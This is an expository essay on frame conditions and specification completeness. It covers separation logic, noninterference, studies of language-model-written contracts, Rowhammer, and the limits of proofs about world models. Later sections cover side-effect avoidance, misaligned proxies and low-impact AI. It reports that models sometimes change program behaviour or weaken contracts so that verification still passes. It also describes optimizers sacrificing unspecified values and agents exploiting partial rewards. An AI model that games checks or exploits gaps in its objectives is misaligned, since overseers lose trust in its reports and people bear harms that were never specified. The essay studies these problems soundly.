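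Even a correct modifies clause can leave out the condition that makes a procedure safe to call. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) gives an example in C, where a function reads the first two numbers in an array called buf and stores their sum in the cell that a pointer called eaten points to. An existing tool generated a contract that requires both pointers to be valid and allows the function to modify only the cell at eaten. The verifier Frama-C proved the contract in full.

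Now suppose buf contains 3 and 5, and the caller makes eaten point to the second element of buf. The function first copies 3 into the cell at eaten, which overwrites the 5. It then adds the second element, now also 3, and gets 6 instead of 8. The function still satisfies its contract, because it changed only the cell at eaten. The contract should also have required that the input and output not overlap.

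### Separation logic and the frame rule

*Separation logic* builds that requirement into its notation. John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed it to reason about programs with pointers, and O'Hearn (2019), in *Separation Logic*, gives an overview. It uses four pieces of notation:

- x ↦ v describes a heap with exactly one cell, at address x, containing v.
- P ∗ Q, read "P and separately Q", means that the heap splits into two parts with no cell in common, and P is true of one part and Q of the other.
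- emp describes a heap with no cells.
- {P} C {Q} means that if program C starts in a state where P is true, it runs without a memory error, and Q is true if it finishes.

The formula x ↦ 0 ∗ y ↦ 0 implies that x and y are different addresses, because ∗ splits memory into two parts and one cell cannot be in both. For the same reason, x ↦ 0 ∗ x ↦ 0 is always false.

The *frame rule*, which O'Hearn says took its name from the frame problem in AI, is:

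from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}, provided that C modifies no variable that occurs free in R

The course notes for Técnico Lisboa's *Software Specification* apply the rule to a heap with two cells. The command [x] := 2 stores 2 in the cell at address x. A basic axiom describes what it does to that cell:

{x ↦ 0} [x] := 2 {x ↦ 2}

Let R be y ↦ 0. The command changes the contents of a cell, but the variables x and y still hold the same addresses, so the proviso is satisfied. The frame rule gives:

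{x ↦ 0 ∗ y ↦ 0} [x] := 2 {x ↦ 2 ∗ y ↦ 0}

The cell at y still contains 0. This inference would be invalid if the ordinary "and", ∧, replaced ∗. The proviso would still hold, but x and y could be the same address, and that cell would now contain 2. The separating conjunction rules this out by requiring x and y to be different addresses.

Because R is arbitrary, this one rule covers any number of non-effects. If R describes a million other cells, the same step proves that all are unchanged. R can even describe a data structure invented after the proof of C. The number of rules does not grow with the size of memory, unlike the number of frame axioms or successor state axioms.

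O'Hearn shows how this helps with a procedure that deletes a binary tree. Its specification is {tree(r)} deletetree(r) {emp}, where tree(r) describes a heap containing the cells of the tree and nothing else. If the tree isn't empty, it consists of a root cell and two subtrees:

root cell ∗ tree(left) ∗ tree(right)

The procedure first calls itself on the left subtree. By the specification, this call turns tree(left) into emp, and the frame rule preserves the rest, with "root cell ∗ tree(right)" as R. The procedure then calls itself on the right subtree, with the root cell as R. Finally, it frees the root cell, which leaves emp. O'Hearn notes that without the frame rule, the specification itself would need some form of frame axioms for the proof to work at the recursive calls.

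The method also works on large programs. Infer, an automatic tool that uses separation logic, was catching thousands of bugs a month at Facebook when O'Hearn wrote the overview.

### Why the frame rule is sound

The frame rule is sound, even though it may look circular, because {P} C {Q} requires C to run without memory errors. In the semantics, the mathematical definition of what programs do, C runs on a heap containing only the cells that P describes. If C tries to read or write any other existing cell, the run *faults*, and {P} C {Q} is false.

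Suppose {P} C {Q} is true, and C starts on a larger heap made of two separate parts, with P true of one and R true of the other. C never faults when run on the P part alone, so every cell it touches is either in that part or allocated by C along the way. C therefore does the same thing on the larger heap, without reading or writing the R part, and ends with Q true of its own part. The proviso ensures that the variables in R also keep their values, so R is still true. The argument also requires that the allocator never hand out a cell already in use.

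The rule would fail if faults didn't count against a triple. On an empty heap, the command [x] := 2 faults and never finishes normally. A definition that considered only normal endings would make {emp} [x] := 2 {emp} true by default. If R is x ↦ 0, the frame rule would then give:

{x ↦ 0} [x] := 2 {x ↦ 0}

This is false, because the cell contains 2 afterwards.

O'Hearn calls the cells that a piece of code touches its *footprint*. If a precondition omits a cell in the footprint, no valid proof of the triple exists. This approach still needs a completeness assumption, but the assumption is now part of the semantics, where memory changes only when a command changes it, instead of depending on each author's list.

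### What an observer can tell apart

A frame condition compares the states before and after one run of a program, while *noninterference* compares two runs. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) for computer systems with several groups of users. One group does not interfere with another if nothing it does affects what the other group sees. To test this, we can run any sequence of commands, then run it again without the first group's commands. The second group must see the same outputs in both runs.

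Suppose a program has a secret variable h and a public variable l. The program satisfies noninterference if any two runs that start with the same l and finish also end with the same l, whatever the starting values of h. The program "l := l + 1" satisfies noninterference, although it would violate a frame condition requiring l to stay unchanged. The program "if h = 0 then l := 0 else l := 1" does not satisfy noninterference, because anyone who sees l afterwards can tell whether h was zero, even though no statement copies h into l.

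Noninterference is useful when some data would change anyway. A clock advances during every run, so a frame condition requiring it to stay still would always fail. Noninterference requires only that the clock not depend on h. A verifier can prove noninterference by placing two copies of a program side by side, with separate variables, and showing that if the two versions of l are equal at the start, they are equal at the end.

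However, someone has to decide what the observer can see. If a program loops h times and then stops, an observer can't learn h from the final value of l but can estimate it by timing the program. The program satisfies the definition above but violates a stricter one that treats running time as observable.

ACSL contracts can similarly limit what a value may depend on. In the corrected contract for the buf example, the value stored at eaten may depend only on the array and its length, so a caller who changes anything else can expect the same result.

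### Can language models write frame conditions?

Writing contracts takes a lot of work. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifying the authorization engine of Amazon Web Services took four expert person-years. Researchers therefore want language models to write the contracts, and several recent studies have tested how well the models do it.

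Fan and colleagues used VeriFast, a verifier for separation logic. They described the intended behaviour of 303 C functions in three ways: in English, as a formal contract, and as a formal contract with further details such as which memory is allocated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o had to supply whatever else VeriFast needed for a proof. VeriFast verified 855 of the 2,727 outputs (31.4%). The rate was 24.6% for the English descriptions and 39.9% for the most detailed contracts. These figures are for whole proofs, so they don't isolate frame conditions. But a VeriFast contract also describes the memory that a function may use, and the proof fails if the model omits a cell the function needs.

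Some mistakes do not cause a verification failure. In 116 outputs, the model's contract was weaker than the intended one, and 114 of these came from English descriptions. In 246 outputs, the model changed what the program itself did or introduced a compiler error. VeriFast checks only that the code and contract agree, so it can accept a changed program if the contract matches the changed code.

Zhou and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on frame conditions. They checked contracts for 84 functions from real C systems, including an embedded database and a parser for security certificates. A contract passed if Frama-C gave no warning about a missing or incomplete modifies clause and proved every goal the clause created, and if a separate analysis agreed with the contract about which inputs each written value depends on. Contracts from Preguss, the best earlier tool, passed for only 28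 of the 84 functions, even though Frama-C had proved 94.0% of their goals.

Those two results are compatible because a missing clause creates no goals to prove. Of the 56 failures, 51 were warnings that the clause was missing or incomplete, and five were failed checks. The test requires more than an ordinary modifies clause, since a contract can name the right locations and still fail because it omits what their values depend on. Even so, the percentage of proved goals alone would have given a very misleading picture of the frame conditions.

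Repeatedly giving a language model the verifier's feedback raised the number of passes to 53. AutoFraming, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, reached 78 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 77 with GPT-5.2. It first uses conventional program analysis to work out three things:

- which locations the function writes to
- which inputs affect each written value
- which pairs of pointers would cause trouble if they overlapped

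It turns the results into frame conditions and has the model write the rest of the contract around them. The model may strengthen these conditions but not delete or weaken them. When the researchers gave the model the analysis but let it write the frame conditions itself, the count fell to 54. They also used AutoFraming to repair the contracts from Preguss. The number of goals rose from 1,378 to 1,687, the share that Frama-C proved rose to 96.8%, and 80 of the 84 functions now passed.

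The sample excludes functions whose contracts need recursive definitions, such as those for linked lists. Preguss passed only 3.3% of the time on these functions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a contract can pass their test while ruling out some harmless calls. The models in both studies are no longer the newest, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the absolute scores.

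*POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) finds the same gap between what a verifier accepts and what a specification should contain. It tests postconditions on mutants, which are deliberately altered versions of a program that a complete postcondition should reject. Language models often write postconditions that are correct for the original program but accept some of the mutants. Most of these postconditions constrain the return value too weakly, but some omit constraints on the state of objects.

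*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example of a model-written specification that OpenJML verifies without errors. The method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The postcondition covers only lowercase letters and requires only that the result be some capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would satisfy it. The specification also has no modifies clause, so under OpenJML's default a caller would have to assume that the method might change anything, although it writes only to a local variable.

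### When memory changes without a write

All these proofs assume that a memory cell keeps its value until a program writes to it. Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014) that real memory chips can behave differently. The main memory of most computers stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. To read one cell, the chip must activate its whole row. If a program makes the chip activate the same row repeatedly, cells in neighbouring rows can lose their charge before the next routine refresh, and their bits flip. This effect is now known as *Rowhammer*.

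Kim and colleagues found such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. As few as 139,000 accesses could flip a bit, and in the worst module about one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable. Their test program caused the errors by repeatedly reading two addresses and clearing the processor's cache so that each read reached the memory chip.

A program that only reads memory satisfies an empty modifies clause. Let x be an address that the program reads and y an address in the next row. The frame rule gives a valid proof that the cell at y keeps its value. But the semantics treats memory as a table of addresses and values, with no rows, electric charges or distances between cells.

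In 2015, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google's Project Zero turned this into an attack. They flipped bits in page tables, the records that determine which physical memory a program may use. An ordinary program could then access all of the computer's memory.

A verifier could add memory rows to the semantics and limit how many times a program may activate a row between refreshes. Somebody would have to find that limit by testing chips, and it would not hold for every chip. In *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020), Jeremie Kim and colleagues flipped bits in some newer chips by activating each neighbouring row about 4,800 times. A proof that relied on the figure of 139,000 activations would have been wrong for those chips.

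## Why is the same proof weaker when the model describes the world?

Rowhammer came as a surprise because manufacturers design memory chips to behave as the semantics requires, and the chips usually do. Nobody designed the server room to fit a model with three fluents, so the person writing the model has to make it accurate.

Reiter's successor state axioms replace a huge number of frame axioms, but Lormand (1998), in the encyclopedia entry *Frame Problem*, called the replacements "hugely and implausibly bold" because they rest on the completeness assumption. When the model describes a building, a verifier has no code to check that assumption against.

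### Two server rooms

Two hypothetical buildings have identical server rooms, and each has a storeroom full of vaccines. In one, the server room's vent opens outdoors, and in the other it opens into the storeroom. The planner opens the vent and closes it again, quickly enough that the servers don't reheat the room before the plan ends.

| | Model's state, both buildings | Vaccines, outdoor vent | Vaccines, storeroom vent |
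|---|---|---|---|
| Start | hot, vent shut, cooler off | good | good |
| After OpenVent | not hot, vent open, cooler off | good | warming |
| After CloseVent | not hot, vent shut, cooler off | good | ruined |

One column is enough for the model's state because the model maps many states of the world to each of its eight states. All its axioms are true in both buildings: opening the vent cools the room, closing it leaves the cooler alone, and so on. The rest of the argument is short:

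1. A valid proof from true premises has a true conclusion, so every theorem of the model is true in both buildings.
2. "The vaccines survive" is true in one building and false in the other.
3. Therefore no theorem of the model implies that the vaccines survive.

The three fluents have the same values in both buildings at every step, and the truth of any sentence about them depends only on those values. So every sentence in the model's vocabulary, provable or not, is true in both buildings or false in both. The verifier issues the same certificate for both. A more powerful theorem prover would not help, because no sentence in the vocabulary would exclude the harm.

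The designer could add a fluent for the vaccines and another for where the vent leads, and the model would then distinguish these two buildings. But it would still not distinguish two buildings whose vents both open outdoors when a bird has nested in one of the ducts. We can keep constructing such pairs as long as the planner's actions can affect something people care about that the vocabulary leaves out. If a vocabulary settled every physical fact, no such pair would exist.

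An engineer could walk down the corridor and see where the vent goes. That visit would provide the reassurance without making the proof any stronger. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. A list of threats can also omit the storeroom, but people are less likely to mistake it for a proof.

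### One formula can cover endlessly many things

It is tempting to blame length. Opening a vent leaves infinitely many things unchanged, the argument goes, so no finite list could state them all. But a finite statement can cover infinitely many cases. "Adding zero leaves every number unchanged" does it in six words. A logician can do the same for the vent by letting a variable stand for any fluent:

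for every fluent f other than RoomHot and VentOpen: f holds after OpenVent if and only if f held before

This formula would be the same length in a model with three million fluents. The frame rule for programs is similarly concise because its R can describe any number of memory cells.

The proof is limited because "every" in logic covers only the members of a particular collection, called the domain. The domain here consists of three fluents, so apart from the two exceptions, "every fluent" means only CoolerOn. In a program verifier, the domain is all of memory, so it already includes any data a caller might store there, even years after the proof.

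A designer can widen the domain so that the model gives a temperature to every physical object in the building, named or unnamed, and add an axiom that opening the vent changes only the temperature of the server room's air. The verifier can then prove that the vaccines stay cold, even though the model has no word for vaccines. But the designer has no more reason than before to believe this stronger claim, and the axiom is false in the building where the vent leads to the storeroom.

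### What if every property counts?

At the extreme, a designer could require that every property except RoomHot and VentOpen stay the same. This requirement covers every other property, but no action that does anything can satisfy it.

We can see why in the small model, which has eight states. Any set of these states defines a property that only those states have, so there are 2⁸ = 256 properties, most of which nobody has named. OpenVent takes the model from one state to a different one, and a property changes if exactly one of the two states has it. Of the 256 properties, 64 belong to both states, 64 to neither, 64 only to the first and 64 only to the second. So OpenVent changes 128 of them, exactly half. The same count applies to any action that changes the state, whether it flips one fluent or all three.

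The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar point in 1987, using an invented predicate to show that whether most things stay the same when somebody acts depends on which properties are counted. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a particle is a *fridgeon* whenever Fodor's fridge is running, so turning on the fridge makes every particle in the universe a fridgeon. People usually justify the law of inertia by observing that most things stay the same, so their justification depends on which properties they count.

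The AI researcher Murray Shanahan pointed out that a logician can state the effects involving fridgeons concisely, for example as Fridgeon(x, s) ≡ FridgeOn(s). The difficulty is to justify leaving them out. The Encyclopedia compares this with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the predicate *grue*, which applies to green things before some time t and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", yet the two claims imply different colors for emeralds after t. Goodman concluded that induction works only with the right predicates, and the same is true of inertia.

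According to Lormand, the AI researchers Drew McDermott and Patrick Hayes protested that such issues had no connection with the original frame problem. Lormand (1990), in *Framing the frame problem*, had already argued that slight variations on familiar AI techniques would deal with "kooky" concepts. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, thought it was a mistake to take Fodor's version of the problem too seriously, but that the concerns behind it were worth addressing.

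These replies seem about right for someone building a robot, who can leave fridgeons out without making the robot work any worse. Certification is harder because leaving something out can also cause harm, as it did with the vaccines. Whoever signs the certificate needs a reason for ignoring fridgeons that would not also justify ignoring vaccines.

One possible rule is to count only changes in a thing itself, not changes in its relations to other things. A particle on the Moon doesn't itself change when Fodor's fridge comes on, so this rule excludes fridgeons. But it also excludes ownership, since selling a lamp changes its owner without altering the lamp. And it would allow a plan to park a van across a fire exit, because the door itself doesn't change.

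### Which changes matter?

Ordinary physical properties cause the same trouble as fridgeons. If a 10-watt motor takes five seconds to open the vent, it uses 50 joules, nearly all of which ends up as heat. That would warm 70 kilograms of air in a room by a little less than a thousandth of a degree. The motor also shakes the wall slightly and stirs the air in the duct. A specification that prohibits any temperature change anywhere would rule out OpenVent, CloseVent and RunCooler in both buildings. It would even rule out a plan with no steps, because the servers keep giving off heat.

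A designer who lists the things a plan must not change will leave some out, but banning all change would rule out every plan. A usable specification therefore has to identify which changes matter and limit them.

Some of this work is factual. Many vaccines need storage between 2 and 8 °C, and a pharmacist can measure how fast a given vaccine loses potency above that. But the specification sets a temperature limit for the vaccines and not for the paint on the storeroom wall because people want the vaccines to work and care little how warm the paint gets. What matters also varies with the task. In the Encyclopedia's teacup example, after moving the cup, a robot making tea needs to take into account that it can now fill the cup, while a robot cleaning the cupboard needs to take into account that the shelf underneath is exposed.

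Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, tries to prove that no specification of a concept like harm can be complete. Let O be the true answer to whether something is harmful and S the answer that the specification gives. The *entropy* H(O) measures in bits how uncertain the true answer is. The *mutual information* I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty goes away once we know the specification's answer. Young's result is that, for a concept that is ambiguous or depends on context,

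I(O; S) < H(O)

Suppose that half of all cases are harmful and that the specification is right 90% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. H(O) is then 1 bit and I(O; S) is about 0.53 bits, so the specification captures only about half of the information. Young proposes the ratio I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of how well a system's specification matches what people mean.

The theorem is weaker than it looks. The two quantities are equal if the true answer follows from the specification's answer, so the strict inequality holds only by assuming that it doesn't. That assumption is plausible for harm, but someone who believes harm can be completely defined would reject it. Young proposes using hardware to limit a machine's speed, force and reach, regardless of its software. Engineers can verify these limits without defining harm, but the limits may not prevent harm that takes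 little force, such as when a vent ruins a room full of vaccines.

### Could physics supply the whole vocabulary?

The strongest reply comes from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who, together with the physicist Max Tegmark, has argued for provably safe AI. When a critic of such proposals wrote in an online debate that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, Omohundro answered that we do have the complete fundamental laws for everyday events.

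Omohundro relied on Sean Carroll's *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). The paper is about the *Core Theory*, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's general relativity. It is an effective field theory, a kind of theory that specifies the energies and interaction strengths at which it applies. Carroll argues that once experiments have tested such a theory within that domain, we can be confident that it will stay accurate there, even if physicists later find something deeper. Omohundro put the upper limit of the tested range at 10¹¹ electronvolts. That is more than ten billion times the energy involved in chemical bonds, which is less than 10 electronvolts.

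If the Core Theory could serve as the world model, the two-buildings argument would fail. A duct that ends in a street and a duct that ends in a storeroom are different arrangements of matter, so a complete physical description would distinguish them. Physics also provides some non-effects that we can trust. Nothing travels faster than light, so opening the vent cannot change anything more than 300,000 kilometres away within the first second.

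Others in the debate objected that complex systems are too hard to simulate. Omohundro replied that simulation is only one way to prove things, and gave the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, velocity v and distance x from its resting point, and the spring has stiffness k, then m·dv/dt = −kx. The total energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx², and it changes at the rate

dE/dt = v(m·dv/dt + kx) = 0

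The energy never changes, so the weight can never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. This proof covers the whole future without simulating any of it, but it holds only if the first equation includes every force on the weight. If somebody bumps the table, E changes and the weight may go past the limit. The proof therefore relies on the completeness assumption again, this time that no other force acts, and the laws of physics do not guarantee that.

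One opponent doubted the physics itself and offered to bet that some common experience depends on physics nobody yet understands. Cosmic rays, for instance, can reach Earth with energies far above 10¹¹ electronvolts. Omohundro replied that such particles are rare and that an adversary would find them extremely hard to produce. I think Omohundro's argument is stronger, but this dispute matters less than how to get from fundamental physics to a model that anyone can use.

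Carroll claims only that "one particular level in one limited regime is now understood". Nobody calculates the airflow through a vent from quantum fields. A participant who agreed with Omohundro about the physics estimated that supercomputers could then simulate about two protons or neutrons from the underlying theory, while the nucleus of a single oxygen atom has 16. Engineers use fluid mechanics instead, and each simplification again maps many states of the world to one state of the model. For example, a simple model of a duct sets the pressure at the outlet to atmospheric pressure. That is about right whether the duct opens onto a street or into a ventilated storeroom, so the model is the same for both buildings.

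The participants disagreed about how far to trust these simplifications. Omohundro's ally argued that physicists know what they are leaving out and why. For example, they ignore the gravity between molecules when they calculate the freezing point of water because it is far too weak to matter, and they can do a more exact calculation if in doubt. The opponent answered that engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, choose them with the help of experiments, and then overbuild to compensate for whatever the equations omit. Both descriptions seem fair, but the ally's defence applies only to things that a physicist has considered and judged negligible, so it doesn't cover the storeroom, which nobody considered.

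Even with the right laws, a model needs a starting state, and the laws of physics don't determine where a builder put a duct. Measuring the starting state can be a huge task. In 2024, Google researchers finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce 1.4 billion terabytes, and the map would show cells and their connections but not atoms.

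Even with a complete physical description and an unlimited computer, the verifier would still need a safety specification. Every action changes the physical state, so the specification could not prohibit all change, and somebody would have to define which arrangements of particles count as a spoiled vaccine. Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, observes that the higher-level sciences have their own concepts and generalisations, and invites anyone who doubts it to try doing chemistry purely in the language of physics. A designer who forgot the vaccines when writing the world model could just as easily forget them when writing the specification, even though the complete vocabulary would make it possible to mention them.

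Omohundro's practical proposal is more modest than a proof from quantum fields. Engineers already have rules for designing bridges and know when those rules work. They could write the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so that anyone could check that a design follows them without trusting the designer. An opponent replied that the rules work for engineers who want the bridge to stand, but someone who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and exploit what the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and wants stronger rules for that reason.

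Omohundro also cited the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit a pier, killing six people. Another participant asked how anyone would prove that a ship will keep its power. The proof is impossibly hard at the level of basic physics but trivial on a circuit diagram, because the diagram leaves out the possibility that a power source fails.

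### Somebody else's database server

The same difficulty arises in pure software, where physics hardly matters. A commenter in the debate, enthusiastic about verified code, said a proof might establish that a C program never writes past the end of a buffer, that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, or even that it meets a complete specification of its own behaviour. The commenter then asked how to prove that the program will never send a series of innocent requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a MySQL 5.1.32 database server somewhere on the internet.

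Suppose the bug makes the server delete another customer's records. The program writes only to its own memory and to a network connection, so a verifier can correctly prove that it never writes to the server's memory. But the server itself deletes the records in response to legal requests. The two-buildings argument also applies to a pair of servers, only one of which has the bug. If they return the same replies until the records disappear, a model that covers only the program and those replies fits both equally well.

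The designer faces the same dilemma as in the server room. A proof checker does not contain the code of every system the program might contact, so any list of protected systems will be incomplete. A rule against affecting anything outside the program would protect the customer's records, but it would also prevent the program from sending any requests.

Omohundro's general answer is to rebuild infrastructure so that people can verify it. Here, the server's owner would prove that no sequence of requests from one customer can alter another customer's records. The program's verifier could then rely on that contract, much as a modular verifier relies on a procedure's contract. This is a good answer for databases, but it would require replacing many old servers first.

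The commenter's other example was a proof that a synthetic piece of DNA poses no indirect threat to human biology. Here the other system is the human body. Nobody has its full specification or can replace it with a version whose behavior is specified by a contract.

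## Can a specification protect things it does not name?

A designer who cannot list everything worth protecting could instead try a general rule, such as "do the job and change as little else as possible". Researchers have looked for such a rule mainly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. They call a change that was not part of the task a *side effect*. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) describes the difficulty of preventing side effects as a version of the frame problem.

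In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote that an objective covering only one aspect of the surroundings "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". An agent with such an objective might cause major disruption as a side effect of gaining a tiny advantage in its task. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to move a box. Its owner also wants it not to break a vase, scratch the furniture or bump into anyone. They consider writing out all such constraints laborious and brittle.

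### Why search makes an omission worse

A missing constraint can matter more when a planner optimizes than when it picks plans at random. Suppose that 1,000 plans cool the server room and meet the specification, and that ten of them blow hot air into the storeroom. Picking a plan at random would ruin the vaccines one time in a hundred. A planner that looks for the cheapest plan might ruin them every time, because pushing heat into the cold storeroom costs less than running a cooler, and the specification doesn't penalize warming the storeroom.

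Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result of this kind. In their model, the world has L attributes, and people's utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in each. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A robot receives a *proxy* utility that includes fewer than L of the attributes and is strictly increasing in each one it includes.

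Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute has its lowest possible value there. If an unmentioned attribute were any higher, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. That would improve the proxy score, so the state would not be final.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. The four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy mentions only revenue and engagement. For illustration, let the lowest value of each attribute be 0, and let the system start with high diversity and well-being:

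| | Revenue, engagement (each) | Diversity, well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy improves all the way down the table. True utility peaks at 20, then falls below its starting value. An engineer who tested the system only as far as the middle row would conclude that the proxy works well.

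The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0. The second theorem gives the condition under which there is no such limit. For every level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be *compact*, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, any state far enough away in any direction is either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every level u, full optimisation brings true utility down to u or lower, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

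The theorem's assumptions also indicate when an omission does little harm. One is that the robot keeps pushing the proxy towards its highest possible value, so the theorem does not cover a planner that stops once the room is below 25 °C. Such a planner may still choose the vent, but it gains nothing by making the room colder. Another is that the unmentioned attributes compete with the mentioned ones for resources. If hot air in the storeroom saved no money, a search for cheap plans would find harmful plans no more often than a random choice would.

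Small errors other than omission can also have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give a little reward for reaching an intermediate stage of a task. In its main example, an agent earns more reward on average by staying at that stage forever than by finishing the task.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Any gain in the proxy would then be a gain in true utility, but they doubted that anyone could reliably make a robot do this for a "large and unknown set of attributes". The second is for people to replace the proxy at regular intervals. They proved that this works for a robot that wastes nothing and moves slowly, as long as each new proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. In the server room, someone would have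 to realise in time that the vaccines are now one of those attributes.

### Monitoring a billion variables

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a list of variables so long and varied that a powerful AI could hardly do anything drastic without disturbing at least one of them. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They thought that constraining a superintelligent AI would take millions or billions of these variables. People don't have to care about the variables themselves, since they are there to reveal when an AI starts making sweeping changes.

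The AI maximises u − μR, where u is its task score, R is a penalty for impact and μ sets how much the penalty counts. The task score has an upper limit, so that the AI cannot justify an enormous impact with an enormous score. Let X be the event that the AI comes on, and let V be the list of values that all the variables take in a given world w. The penalty compares the future with and without the AI:

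R = max over w of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

This formula works poorly when the list is long. Suppose the list contains the condition of the vaccines and 40 other yes-or-no variables, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. The 40 variables have about a trillion combinations. If the AI ruins the vaccines and changes nothing else, the probability of each combination with good vaccines falls from one in a trillion to zero, and the probability of each combination with ruined vaccines rises from zero to one in a trillion. R is therefore about one in a trillion, even though the AI is certain to ruin the vaccines. The formula would heavily penalize an AI that forced the whole world into one predictable state, which was the main worry, but would barely penalize one that did a single definite harm. A designer could fix this by comparing the variables one at a time. The difference for the vaccines would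 then be 1, the highest possible value.

Even with that repair, the AI calculates R from its own predictions. If it doesn't know where the duct leads, it will predict the same future for the vaccines whether or not it opens the vent. And if the vaccines are not on the list, spoiling them will not noticeably affect the things that are, such as Io or the Shanghai stock exchange.

Someone also has to choose μ. The obvious method is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and reduce it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a million reductions might produce no action and the next might produce a dangerous one. There might not be a useful setting at all, because people would notice and discuss anything the AI achieved, and that attention is itself an impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested exempting the AI's intended output from the penalty,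 but then nothing limits the harm the output can do.

Amodei and colleagues had suggested a similar penalty, based on the distance between the future under the agent's plan and the future if the agent did nothing. Leike and colleagues object that both proposals are probably sensitive to the choice of variables and distance measure. To make those choices, a designer has to decide what matters, much as when writing an ordinary specification.

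### Asking which changes are allowed

A planner can also ask a person what it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, divides the features of the world into three groups. The planner may change *free* features and must not change *locked* ones, while *unknown* features could be either. It treats every unknown feature as locked until a person says it is free. Its plan must never pass through a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value, even if the plan would later restore it.

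People would soon tire of answering questions about every feature, so the planner first works out which questions could matter. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to turn off a switch in an office. The algorithm goes like this:

1. Assume that all the unknown features are free, and find the best plan. It crosses a carpet and dirties it, so the carpet is relevant.
2. Lock the carpet and plan again. The best plan now moves a box and opens a door, so these are relevant too.
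3. Lock other combinations of the relevant features and plan again each time, adding any new features that the plans would change.
4. Stop when every combination of relevant features has been covered.

In the office example, this leaves four relevant features. Another box and another door are excluded because no best plan would affect them, whatever the answers were. Zhang and colleagues proved that the procedure finds every plan that could be best under some set of answers. They also found a shortcut that here avoids computing 11 of the 16 combinations.

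If the planner may ask about only k features, it chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*. The regret of a question is how much better the planner could have done by asking a different one, and the maximum is over all the answers the person might give. In the server room, suppose that cooling the room is worth 100 points, opening the vent costs 1 and running the cooler costs 10. Doing nothing is always allowed and is worth 0. The planner may ask about either VentOpen or CoolerOn:

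- If it asks about the vent, the worst case is that only the cooler is free. The planner does nothing and gets 0, but by asking about the cooler it would have got 90.
- If it asks about the cooler, the worst case is that only the vent is free. The planner gets 0 instead of 99.

The maximum regrets are 90 and 99, so it asks about the vent. Zhang and colleagues proved that their method always finds a question with the smallest maximum regret. In 1,500 simulated offices with ten carpets each, it matched an exhaustive search wherever they ran both and took much less time. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, covers the case where no plan is yet known to be safe. The planner then tries to ask about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

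This method can protect the vaccines even though neither the question nor the model mentions them. A building manager who knows where the duct leads would refuse permission to open the vent. One who pictures only a metal flap would allow it, and the planner would then ruin the vaccines without violating the guarantee that it changes only the features it has permission to change. That guarantee assumes that the planner knows the complete model, including every feature its actions affect, and that the answers to its questions are right.

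The wording of the question also matters. Zhang and colleagues discuss *revertible* features, which the planner may change if it restores them by the end. Many managers would agree to let a vent open for a few minutes and then close, even though this is the plan that ruins the vaccines.

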